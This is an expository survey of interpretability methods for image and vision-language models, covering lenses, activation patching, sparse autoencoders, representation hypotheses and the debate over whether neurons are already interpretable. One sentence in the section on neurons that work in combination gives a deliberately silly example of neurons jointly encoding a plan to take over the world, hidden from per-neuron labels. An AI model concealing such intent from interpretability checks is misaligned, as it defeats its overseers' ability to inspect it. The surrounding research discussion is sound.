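The team built nine of the 15 models by pairing each of three language models (OLMo, Qwen2 and Llama 3) with each of three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). It trained only a small network connecting each pair, using detailed captions, so the language models could not adapt to images. The other six were existing vision-language models, including LLaVA 1.5.

For each model and layer, the team took 100 random patches and asked GPT-5 whether any of the five words a lens returned fitted the patch. The test was lenient, since a word counted if it named something visible in or immediately around the patch, named something elsewhere in the picture, or was conceptually related. But leniency can't account for most of the score, because an almost untrained connecting network scored only about 12 per cent, and at least 65 per cent of the fitting words named something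 directly visible.

The team also labelled 1,020 cases by hand, and GPT-5 agreed with those labels 84 per cent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so this is decent agreement, but a fair number of cases remain disputed. With 100 patches per model and layer, differences of a few points between individual models could easily be sampling noise, but the gap between 24 and 68 per cent is far too big for that.

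The logit lens improved with depth. It scored below 25 per cent in the early layers of all nine models, but reached 60 to 80 per cent in the late layers of those built on OLMo. A tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer so that the reading matches the model's final prediction, gave slightly better results on one of four models and worse results on the other three. This is probably because the model was never trained to predict anything at an image patch, so its final prediction there is the wrong thing to match.

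#### What the readings depend on

DINOv2 was trained without text, but its visual tokens were about as interpretable as those of CLIP and SigLIP. When DINOv2 was paired with Llama 3, 77 per cent of its tokens were interpretable with LatentLens. Models using DINOv2 wrote worse captions, averaging 4.4 out of 10 against 6.8 for models using the other encoders, so a model can have interpretable visual tokens and still describe images badly.

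The connecting network learned from captions, so these results don't show that a purely visual network arrives at word-like representations by itself. To measure the effect of captioning, the team trained a connecting network for OLMo and CLIP to answer "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. The share of interpretable tokens fell by 34 percentage points, and the remaining readings were generic words such as "upper" and "background". Training on captions therefore produces much of the match with words. However, a single linear layer trained on captions did as well as the larger connecting network, so the match doesn't require much reshaping of the encoder's output. The team ran this check on CLIP, but it would be most informative on DINOv2.

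The readings also aren't unique. Retraining the connecting network from a different random start changed about half of the top five words, usually to similar ones.

Visual tokens best matched words from the middle layers of the language model, even at the input. In OLMo with SigLIP, visual tokens at the input were closest to words at layer 8, and in Qwen2 with SigLIP they were closest to words at layer 16 throughout. A word enters the model without context and gains it over several layers, whereas an image encoder has already combined a visual token with the rest of the picture before it enters. In the nine controlled models, visual tokens then changed little for many layers. The embedding lens compares these already processed vectors with words that have no context yet, which helps explain why it misses so much.

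Results on the six existing models were more mixed. The two Molmo models did best, and the larger one, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78 per cent. LLaVA 1.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 55 to 62 per cent, but Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B scored only 33 to 35. The paper doesn't explain these low scores, and size alone can't be the reason, because the larger Molmo model is bigger than both. Most visual tokens in those two models may encode things that have no short description, or the stored phrases may match them poorly.

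The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody has shown that these readings matter to the model's output. A visual token can resemble the word "clock" without any later layer using the resemblance. When a reviewer asked how the team knew that the top five words reflected anything that influences the model, *LatentLens* records that they didn't know. They had tried deleting 30 per cent of the interpretable or the uninterpretable tokens to compare the effect on captions, but they left the results out because some models behaved strangely.

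### Why matched images are hard to make

Activation patching can supply that kind of causal evidence, but it needs a closely matched pair of inputs. For example, a language model should complete "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to" with "Anna". A researcher can make the second input by replacing "Anna" with "Ruth", another single-token name. The other tokens and their positions stay the same, so any difference between the two runs comes from the name.

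Suppose a researcher has a photograph of a puppy lying on grass and wants to change only the animal. A goat would differ in outline, colouring and shadow, and it would cover different patches, leaving different grass visible. A position that held an ear in one picture may hold grass in the other, so copying an activation between the pictures changes several things at once.

The early solution was to damage the image instead of replacing it. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted a tracing method from language models to BLIP, a vision-language model with a separate question encoder. In BLIP the words of the question draw on the image through *cross-attention*, meaning attention layers that connect one input to the other. The team multiplied all 577 image vectors by random noise, which led the model to give wrong answers, and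 then restored single activations from the undamaged run. They measured the effect as

restoration = (patched − damaged) ÷ (clean − damaged)

where each term is the probability of the correct answer in that run. If the model gives "brown" a probability of 0.8 with the clean image, 0.2 with the damaged one and 0.5 after patching, the restoration is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or one half.

Over 200 questions about colours, only the last of the 12 layers in BLIP's question encoder and the last three layers of the part that writes the answer had much effect. Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP might process words and images separately until the end, or that its last layers might override weaker effects from earlier ones. They acknowledged that they couldn't explain why adding more noise didn't always make performance worse.

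A third explanation is that the noise created the pattern. Noisy vectors are unlike anything the model received in training, so its response to them may reveal little about how it handles real images. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* by replacing the noise with pairs of real images. Their method, NOTICE, takes pairs of dataset images whose labels differ in one element, such as "puppy, lying, grass" and "goat, lying, grass". Other pairs showed objects in different states or faces with different expressions. The model had to choose between two answers, for example whether a person looked happy or angry.

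On BLIP and LLaVA, noise again pointed only to the last MLP layers, while the image pairs pointed to the middle layers. For BLIP, the team also made pairs by using the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint one part of a picture, for example changing a man sitting on sand to a man sitting on a chair. These pairs gave nearly the same pattern as the photographs, although the repainted images occasionally had artefacts such as extra fingers.

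Golovanevsky and colleagues also support their method by pointing out that the middle layers are the ones that matter in language models. That argument is somewhat circular if the aim is to find out whether models process images as they process text. The agreement between photographs and repainted pictures is better evidence because it doesn't depend on any assumption about whether they do.

The photographs are not perfectly matched either, since two pictures labelled "grass" show different grass. The team cites Vilas and colleagues to argue that this hardly matters, because vision transformers recognise objects whatever the background. But Vilas and colleagues found that deleting the background cut the share of object patches with the correct reading from 72 to 45 per cent. Background can make a difference, so the repainted pictures are worth having despite their flaws.

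The patching also revealed attention heads that mattered across all the tasks. Of the three in BLIP, one linked words to the matching parts of the picture, one mostly turned attention away from those parts, and one reduced attention to a few uninformative image patches that otherwise dominated. In LLaVA, the seven heads that mattered for both images and text had only this last role. The evidence for these roles comes from attention patterns and is weaker than the patching evidence.

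Neo and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions in LLaVA and found that the model does draw directly on an object's visual tokens, in its middle to late layers. Heads that do this only for particular tasks would not appear on a list of heads that matter for every task.

These patching studies all avoided the alignment problem by copying activations at positions that correspond across images. Palit's team and Golovanevsky's team used the positions of words, which line up because both images come with the same question. Joseph's swap from cat to dog used the class token, which also has a fixed position. The studies can show where information about the picture affects the answer, but they reveal much less about what each patch contributes, because none copied activations from a patch in one image to a patch in another. Replacing tokens with an average, as in the LLaVA experiment,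 is currently more useful for that and needs no matched image.

### One-way and two-way attention

The direction of attention creates a further difficulty. In a language model, each word attends only to itself and earlier words, so changing the fifth word of a sentence can affect the activations for that word and later ones, but leaves those for the first four exactly the same at every layer.

In a vision transformer, changing one patch can alter every position after a single attention layer, and information can pass between patches in both directions. Joseph notes that it is often unclear which way information is flowing, and that some concepts from language models stop making sense. An *induction head*, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. Patches have no "earlier" or "next" in this sense, so someone looking for induction heads in an image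 model would first have to decide what counts as one.

Models like LLaVA combine two-way attention in the image encoder with one-way attention in the language model. The encoder mixes information across image tokens, which probably explains why replacing only an object's own tokens did less damage than replacing the neighbouring tokens as well.

In the one-way stage, if the image comes before the question, the visual tokens can't draw on the question, so their activations are the same whatever the user asks. The model can only select what is relevant to the question at the later text positions. This makes the language-model half of LLaVA easier to trace than its image encoder.

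### Failures of the tools and failures of the models

The logit lens's low scores on visual tokens were mostly caused by a problem with the tool. The finding that only BLIP's last layers matter was also caused by the method, in this case the use of noise, since using matched images in the same model produced a different result. Joseph's "abaya" result seems to come from a problem with the category list.

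The background patches that read as the missing object are a different case. The reading is correct, in that the activation does favour that category. But an activation at a patch's position can also describe other parts of the image, because vision transformers move information between positions.

Some failures come from the model rather than the interpretability tool. William Rudman reports in a talk abstract, *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, that the image encoders of multimodal models place geometrically different shapes in the same region of activation space. The models also score close to zero when asked to count the sides of abstract shapes. If an encoder hardly distinguishes two shapes, a lens that gives them the same label accurately reflects the encoder, and a better lens won't help.

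The network may have confused the apple with a bagel, or the "bagel" reading in the middle of the apple may be unreliable because no one trained the category matrix on single patches. The same uncertainty applies to the two models in which LatentLens could interpret only a third of the visual tokens. *LatentLens* suggests pushing a visual token towards a different word and checking whether the caption changes to match, which would help distinguish these explanations.

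## Neurons, directions and regions as units of description

A lens or a patching experiment usually deals with a whole activation. To explain how a network arrives at its output, researchers also need to break activations into parts, and they disagree about which parts to use. The candidates are single neurons, directions that combine many neurons, and bounded regions of activation space. Researchers have argued for each of the three in image models, and work on language models is relevant to all of them.

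### The neuron for cats and cars

Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. One example in InceptionV1, labelled 4e:55 in Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. Neurons like this were a serious obstacle to tracing circuits, because a strong connection from 4e:55 to a neuron in the next layer could carry information about cats, cars or both.

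The leading explanation was superposition, which Olah and colleagues proposed for InceptionV1 in 2020. Two years later, Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* studied it in very small networks. One of the arrangements it reports fits five features into two dimensions.

Suppose the five features point in evenly spaced directions, 72 degrees apart. We can test for a feature by taking the inner product of the activation with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, it scores 1, its two neighbours score about 0.31, and the other two score about −0.81. Ignoring scores below 0.5 correctly leaves only the first feature. But if the first and third features are both active at strength 1, they score only about 0.19 each, while the second, which is absent, scores about 0.62. Superposition therefore works only when features are *sparse*, meaning that few are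 active at the same time. Hundreds of dimensions can hold far more directions with little overlap than two can.

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is only one possible cause. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three others. The simplest is that features are perpendicular to one another but don't line up with the neurons. For example, two features that lie along the diagonals of a two-neuron space each involve both neurons, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The other two causes are features that the network stores non-linearly and composite representations that don't break down into features at all.

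### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

If features are directions that combine neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. Sparse autoencoders became the usual tool after *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model. The mathematics is older and draws partly on the study of vision. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) describes the method as a variant of dictionary learning and cites a 1997 paper by Olshausen and Field, which asked whether V1, the first visual area of the cortex, uses a sparse code.

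The autoencoder rewrites an activation *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a fixed offset, each *d* is a direction in the dictionary, and each *f* is the strength of that direction for this input, which can be zero but not negative. Training looks for the directions and strengths that minimise

squared error + λ × (*f*₁‖*d*₁‖ + *f*₂‖*d*₂‖ + … + *f*ₙ‖*d*ₙ‖)

The squared error is the squared distance between *x* and its reconstruction, ‖*d*‖ is the length of a direction, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes use of the dictionary. If the penalty left out the lengths, training could shrink it by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions.

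Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 3 whenever a certain pattern appears, so that *x* = (3, 3). A dictionary with one direction per neuron, (1, 0) and (0, 1), needs strengths of 3 and 3, which add up to 6. A single diagonal direction of length one, about (0.71, 0.71), gives the same reconstruction with a strength of 4.24. The penalty is lower for the diagonal, so a pattern that recurs across several neurons tends to get its own entry.

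The penalty also makes every strength slightly too small. With λ = 0.1, the best strength in this example is 4.19, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error. Some newer versions drop the penalty and limit the number of active entries instead.

A bigger problem is that the objective rewards accurate reconstructions built from few parts, whether or not the network uses those parts. Autoencoders can score well on common summary metrics even when the network is untrained and its weights are random. A good score therefore needs support from other evidence.

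### New curve detectors in an old network

Gorton applied the method to InceptionV1, where the problem had first come up, by training autoencoders on the five early layers that Olah's team had catalogued. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many entries as the layers had neurons.

The curve detectors were a natural test, since they are probably the best understood neurons in the network. The known family has no neuron for curves at some orientations. Gorton fed the network artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some dictionary entries closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves at the missing orientations, which the network had represented in combinations of neurons.

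Gorton also examined a "double curve" neuron, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three entries, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty. As the penalty rose, the double-curve entry weakened and the other two grew stronger.

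That fits superposition, but raising the penalty changes the autoencoder, not InceptionV1. A more direct test would remove one of the single-curve directions from the network and check whether later layers lose only their response to the matching curves. Gorton relied instead on images that activate each feature, including artificial images, and sampled weak activations as well as strong ones. Gorton calls the work a very early report that offers examples, not a systematic case.

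Some layers of InceptionV1 have parallel branches that use grids of different sizes. Gorton trained the first autoencoders on single branches, assuming that each feature would stay mostly within one. When Gorton trained an autoencoder on all the branches of one layer together, even the feature most concentrated in the original branch had only about 80 per cent of its weight there. Studying one branch, like studying one neuron, therefore misses part of what the layer represents.

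### The linear representation hypothesis

The assumption behind all this has a name, the *linear representation hypothesis*. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, give it an exact form. An activation *a*, which is a list of *d* numbers, equals *zD*, where *D* is a dictionary of *c* directions and *z* lists the strength of each. Three conditions must hold:

1. **Overcompleteness.** The dictionary has far more directions than the activation has numbers (*c* ≫ *d*).
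2. **Quasi-orthogonality.** Any two directions are nearly perpendicular. When all directions have length one, the inner product of any two lies between −ε and ε, for some small number ε.
3. **Sparsity.** Each activation uses at most *k* directions, and *k* is much smaller than *c*.

The conditions depend on one another. A space of 768 dimensions can have at most 768 exactly perpendicular directions, so some directions in a larger dictionary must overlap. Sparsity keeps this overlap from causing the kind of confusion in the five-feature example.

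Other researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for a weaker claim. In a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, it means only that networks represent concepts as directions, and superposition is a second hypothesis that builds on it. Evidence against the second or third condition therefore counts against Fel and colleagues' version, but the weaker one could still be true.

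### A test on a model that learned without text

Fel and colleagues tested the hypothesis on the base-size DINOv2. The model represents each image as 261 tokens: 256 for patches, one class token and four *registers*, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch. Each token's activation has 768 numbers. The dictionary had 32,000 entries, about 42 for every number in an activation, and at most 8 could be active per token.

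Ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to find different features each time someone retrains them. To prevent this, the team made every dictionary entry a weighted average of real activations, using 128,000 representative ones from 1.4 million ImageNet pictures. With 8 of its 32,000 entries per token, the dictionary reconstructed more than 88 per cent of the variance in the activations. This is good evidence that the method transfers to a model that has never processed text.

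#### What the entries are for

The team then measured which entries matter for naming the main object in a picture, dividing the picture into its parts (segmentation) and estimating depth. For each task they used a linear probe on DINOv2's activations. Because the probe is linear, they could calculate an entry's importance for a given answer by multiplying its average strength by how much one unit of it changes that answer.

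The tasks relied on largely different entries. Segmentation used entries that respond to the borders of objects. Depth estimation used three families that correspond to cues people can use with one eye closed. Naming objects used a much wider range, including a strange group called "Elsewhere" concepts, which are active across a picture except on the object being named.

Someone who looks only at where an Elsewhere concept is active will find grass, sky or furniture and may mislabel it as a background detector, although the useful information is in the area where it is inactive. As with the background patches in image classifiers that a lens decodes as the missing object, the network keeps information about an object at positions that don't show it. But the probe that names objects was trained on ImageNet's labels, so the result shows what a classifier can do with DINOv2's features, not that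 DINOv2 itself names objects.

#### Where sparse directions fall short

Other measurements fitted the hypothesis less well:

- Some directions in the dictionary overlap much more than the second condition allows. The hundred most important entries for each task are also more alike than random entries from the same dictionary.
- Some entries come in opposite pairs, which look like the two ends of one scale and not like two features.
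- Within one image, the tokens form a connected cloud with few dimensions. Part of this is because neighbouring patches have similar positions, but the cloud remained when the team removed the information about position.
- The representations are partly dense, meaning that more is active at once than a strictly sparse code would allow.

Some of the overlap could come from the method. Real activations aren't spread evenly in all directions, so a dictionary made of averages of them will probably have entries that resemble one another. But this can't explain the second half of the first point, because the random entries come from the same dictionary.

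The 88 per cent figure doesn't settle the matter either, because a dictionary with enough entries can approximate a smooth curve with short overlapping pieces, just as straight segments can approximate a circle. The reconstruction would be good, but the list of entries would give little indication that they all belong to one curve.

### Regions between archetypes

Fel and colleagues propose a different picture, the *Minkowski representation hypothesis*, in which a token is a sum of several mixtures and each mixture blends a few typical cases, or *archetypes*. A token on a rabbit might be close to "rabbit" among animals, to "brown" among colours and to "fluffy" among textures. The blends are *convex*, meaning their weights are never negative and add up to one, so each blend lies between its archetypes. The hypothesis is named after the Minkowski sum of two sets, which contains every sum of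 a point from the first and a point from the second. On this view, a concept is a bounded region, an idea the team links to Peter Gärdenfors's theory of how people form concepts.

Take a space of two dimensions with two pairs of archetypes. The first pair is (0, 0) and (4, 0), and its blends are all the points on the line between them. The second pair is (0, 0) and (0, 2). Adding any blend of the first pair to any blend of the second gives a rectangle 4 wide and 2 high. The token (3, 1) lies inside it:

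- The first blend is 25 per cent (0, 0) and 75 per cent (4, 0), which gives (3, 0).
- The second is half (0, 0) and half (0, 2), which gives (0, 1).

Suppose a researcher tries to strengthen the first property by adding 3 along the first axis. The token moves to (6, 1), which is outside the rectangle. Reaching that point by blending would take weights of 150 per cent and −50 per cent, which the hypothesis rules out. If features are directions, the token at (6, 1) just has the first property more strongly. If they are regions, the researcher can go no further than (4, 1), where the token fully matches the archetype.

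This matters for anyone who steers a model by adding a direction to its activations. But misbehavior at (6, 1) would support the region hypothesis only if researchers had first worked out the archetypes and then correctly predicted where the misbehavior starts. A network's activations in training all lie within some range, so a big enough push will make the model misbehave under either hypothesis.

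Finding the archetypes is also hard, because different sets can give the same region. Moving the first pair to (1, 0) and (5, 0) and the second to (−1, 0) and (−1, 2) produces the same rectangle. A researcher can't tell the two sets apart from the finished activations alone, and would have to look at the parts of the network that supply each blend.

Fel and colleagues suggest that each attention head supplies one of the convex mixtures that add up to an activation. The weights in a head's mixture are never negative and add up to one, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads, so an attention layer does compute a sum of convex mixtures. However, the vectors in each mixture change with the image, so this doesn't guarantee fixed archetypes like "rabbit" that hold across images. MLP layers also add to the residual stream, and they don't compute convex mixtures. Fel and colleagues present the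 hypothesis as a refinement to explore, which seems about right for the evidence.

If the argument from attention works for DINOv2, it should also work for language models, because they use the same kind of attention heads.

### Loops and curves in language models

Language models have structure that single directions describe badly, but so far it looks more like curves than filled regions. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability startup Goodfire, collects examples. The days of the week and the months of the year form loops, according to four papers published between 2024 and 2026. Years in history lie along a smooth curve, as does the count of characters in a line of text.

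A single direction isn't enough to represent the months of the year if they are spaced evenly around a circle, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0). Moving an activation in a straight line from January to July takes it through (0, 0), which is equally far from every month. To pass through the months in between, the activation has to move around the circle. Two directions still define the plane containing the circle, so the weak form of the linear hypothesis holds, but "month" isn't one direction that can be stronger or weaker.

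The circle of months doesn't fit the region hypothesis very well either. In a convex region, any point halfway between two members is also a member, but the point halfway between January and July isn't a month. The circle and the region hypothesis share only the implication that moving far enough in a straight line leads to a meaningless point.

Similar shapes appear in other kinds of model. Goodfire cites work on image models in which colours lie on smooth surfaces arranged by hue, saturation and lightness, and the layout of objects in a picture reappears in activation space. In a model trained on genomes, the tree of life lies on a complicated curved surface. This is one of the better examples of a finding, not just a method, that holds for text, images and scientific data.

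Goodfire calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable". That is a fair description of the evidence that such structure exists, but the examples are mostly things with a natural order or cycle, where one would expect curves. It is much less clear what shape "rabbit" and "mortgage" would form. Causal tests are also rarer than plots of curves. The study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku included one, which makes its evidence stronger than most.

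### The case for going back to neurons

Nick Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, co-authored the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. In October 2026 he said that he and his co-authors had misread it. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, argues that most neurons in both image and language models are understandable as they are, and that researchers don't need to untangle a network before they study it.

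He now describes 4e:55 as a detector of V shapes. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen from an angle. According to Head Topics, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape.

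People are good at finding a common thread after the fact. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay sympathetic to Cammarata, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, then explains that they all come from Italy. A clever enough interpreter could probably find a link for many random lists, so a description should be judged by whether it predicts the neuron's response to new inputs. The pool table and the snail are encouraging evidence for "V shape", because neither "cat" nor "car" would have suggested them. A systematic test would score many unfamiliar shapes in advance and compare how well "V shape" and "cat or car" predict the neuron's response. It should include the cat legs from the 2020 description, which fit a V less obviously.

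Cammarata also withdraws the other main piece of evidence from InceptionV1. In 2019, he and Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across neurons that detect dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing cars in spare capacity. This would require a later neuron to recover the car from the combination, and Cammarata now says none does. He also says he never saw a second circuit of this kind.

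The last layer of InceptionV1 was hard to interpret, but Cammarata attributes this to the network's design. When he retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a bigger network had several for different kinds. If superposition were the main response to a shortage of neurons, the smaller versions should have had the most mixed neurons instead. These experiments are probably the strongest evidence in the essay because they change the network rather than redescribe it, although the results still depend on what counts as "easy to interpret".

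He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron gains related functions during training. One language-model neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The idea comes from the 2021 paper on CLIP's neurons, so, like superposition, it moved from image models to language models.

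### What the 90 per cent figure means

A neuron's activation in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each sign, or *pole*, separately. In a preliminary audit, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand another 2 to 4 per cent.

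It is tempting to compare this with a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, which in 2023 found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures aren't comparable:

- **The model.** The earlier figure is for GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller network.
- **The unit.** If a neuron is positive for legal terms and negative for recipes, it is one neuron with two jobs, or two poles with one job each.
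- **The standard.** "One main job" with offshoots is a looser test than the automated scoring of 2023, and the share depends on how many weak activations the auditor counts. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

Cammarata acknowledges the problem with thresholds and says that he included a number partly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

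A closer comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, much smaller than the gap between 1.7 and 70 per cent. But the standard also changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from better tools and how much from a more generous definition.

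According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks that it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports two harsher reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be right, because a person can know the main function of most neurons and still not know how millions of them produce an answer.

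#### The first follow-up studies

Cammarata's colleagues published the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. It argues that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. The paper tests descriptions in several ways, such as using them to simulate a neuron's activations and to write new inputs that should activate it. It also uses random directions as a baseline, which is a useful safeguard against the Italian-kiwifruit problem, since the descriptions mean very little if random directions get equally good ones.

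The evidence for sparsity in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) comes from a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few "expert" blocks chosen from a larger set. The test keeps only the most active neurons for each token, sets the rest to zero, and measures how much the model's prediction error, or loss, increases. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent.

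inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with the same allowed rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs per token falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number it needs is about twenty times higher. Both sides can find support here. If the aim is to understand one neuron, larger models may well be easier, as Cammarata expects. If the aim is to explain one prediction, the list of neurons to account for gets longer.

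Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examine what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the Gospel of John. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

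The 1 per cent figure counts only neurons that add unrelated concepts at once, so it could miss neurons that add one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another. Still, the "John" neuron is comparable to the V shape example in images, because in each case a single function connects inputs that look unrelated. Shone and Dunlap can read a neuron's contribution as words because a language model outputs words. DINOv2 doesn't, so repeating the study on it would first require another way to describe what a neuron contributes.

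#### Neurons that work in combination

Even if every neuron had one clear job, combinations of neurons could carry additional information. *Hindustan Times* illustrates Nanda's worry about this with a deliberately silly example, in which a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. Labeling each part correctly wouldn't reveal the plan. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that it is still an open question how much combinations matter.

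Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a language model got a fact wrong, so the fact was not stored in any single neuron. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, which is a more hopeful result than Nanda's example would suggest.

The missing curve detectors are the best available test case for images. Gorton found them in early layers, where neurons were already fairly clear, while Cammarata's explanation for messy neurons concerns late layers, so both could be right about InceptionV1. But if later neurons use the combinations Gorton found to respond to curves at the missing orientations, then a list of neurons leaves out something the network uses, however clean each neuron is. Researchers could check this by removing one of those combinations and measuring which responses the next layer loses.

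## Whether text and images share concepts and circuits inside one model

A photograph of a dog and the word "dog" enter a vision-language model as very different numbers. If the model ends up treating them alike, researchers could label its features using text, where labelling is easier, and reuse the labels on images. The claim that text and images share something inside a model can mean three things:

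- The same features respond to a thing and to its name.
- The same circuits process both.
- Models trained separately, some on text and some on images, converge on one structure.

None of these guarantees the others. Different circuits can activate the same feature, and two separate models can both place dogs close to wolves without sharing any features.

### Features that respond to a thing and its name

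In 2021 a team at OpenAI led by Gabriel Goh described *multimodal neurons* in CLIP. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man and the written word "spider". The neuron was in CLIP's image encoder, so the word was input as a picture of letters, not as a token. In 2024 Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet using only text, and some of its features also responded to images. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, was active for both text that mentioned the bridge and a photograph of it. Claude itself had been trained on images, so the result doesn't show that a model trained only on text would have features that also respond to images.

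Venhoff and colleagues came closer to testing this with their frozen model, in which a linear layer connects CLIP to the language model Gemma-2-2b-it. The language model's weights never changed, so its features were still the ones it had learned from text. The team could therefore use existing text autoencoders to check how well visual tokens fitted those features at each of the 26 layers. They measured three things:

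- How far the autoencoder's reconstruction was from the visual token's activation.
- What share of the dictionary was active at once. This should be small if visual tokens resemble text.
- How often the description of at least one of the three most active features matched something in the image, according to GPT-4o.

The first two measurements used 5,000 examples and the third used 1,000, with text containing the same information for comparison. The team left out features active on more than 5 per cent of the images. All three measurements converged around layer 18. Before that layer, the visual tokens were a poor fit, and the team concluded that they are misaligned with the language model's early layers.

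The autoencoders may fit visual tokens poorly in early layers partly because each one was trained only on text from its own layer, while LatentLens found that visual tokens already resemble middle-layer representations of words when they enter the language model. The two studies used different models, so this explanation is only a guess, but researchers could test it by applying the layer-18 autoencoder to visual tokens at layer 2.

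The training did not reward a good fit with the autoencoders, so the late convergence is fairly good evidence that visual information can end up in features learned from text. However, the linear layer learned from 595,000 captioned images and 665,000 instruction examples, and the resulting model was fairly weak. It scored 39.6 per cent on GQA, a test of questions about images, compared with 62.0 per cent for LLaVA 1.5, whose training also adjusts the language model.

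#### Forcing a fit

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same late convergence in two Gemma models but not in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, where visual tokens fitted the text features poorly at every layer. The poor fit could come from the LLaMA autoencoders, since LatentLens found words for most visual tokens in a model that combined Llama 3 with DINOv2. But that model also had a different connecting network and more detailed captions, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Either way, researchers can't assume that a text dictionary will work on images.

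The team's method, VISTA, trains the linear layer to produce the fit, so it can't show that one arises unaided. It adds a second term to the usual loss:

total loss = error in predicting the answer + error in reconstructing the visual tokens

The loss uses the text autoencoder for reconstruction. With this loss, visual tokens fitted the text features from the first layer onwards, even in LLaMA. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B-it, feature descriptions matched the image about three times as often.

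The team then tested whether the text features could control the model's image descriptions. In a photograph of a cat on a couch, they subtracted the "cat" direction from the visual tokens covering the cat, and the description changed to a person on the couch. When they added the "dog" direction, the description changed to a dog. A language model scored similar edits on 100 images, giving 2 to a successful edit that kept the description true to the rest of the picture, 1 to a successful edit with invented details, and 0 to a failure.

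With DINOv2, VISTA averaged 1.43 for removing objects and 1.46 for replacing them, 35 and 47 per cent higher than the best competing methods, which scored 1.06 and 0.99. When the team trained the linear layer without the additional loss, the same edits scored 0.22 and 0.06, so the loss made the text directions usable.

The gains over other methods are harder to interpret, because the competing methods edited CLIP's image encoder while the best VISTA results used DINOv2. With CLIP, VISTA scored 0.40 and 0.18, far below the competitors. One likely reason is that its features located objects less accurately with CLIP. When a feature named an object, the visual token that activated it most strongly was inside the object's bounding box only 20 per cent of the time with CLIP, compared with 93 per cent with DINOv2. A fairer comparison would also train an ordinary vision autoencoder on DINOv2.

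#### Features that are mostly visual or mostly verbal

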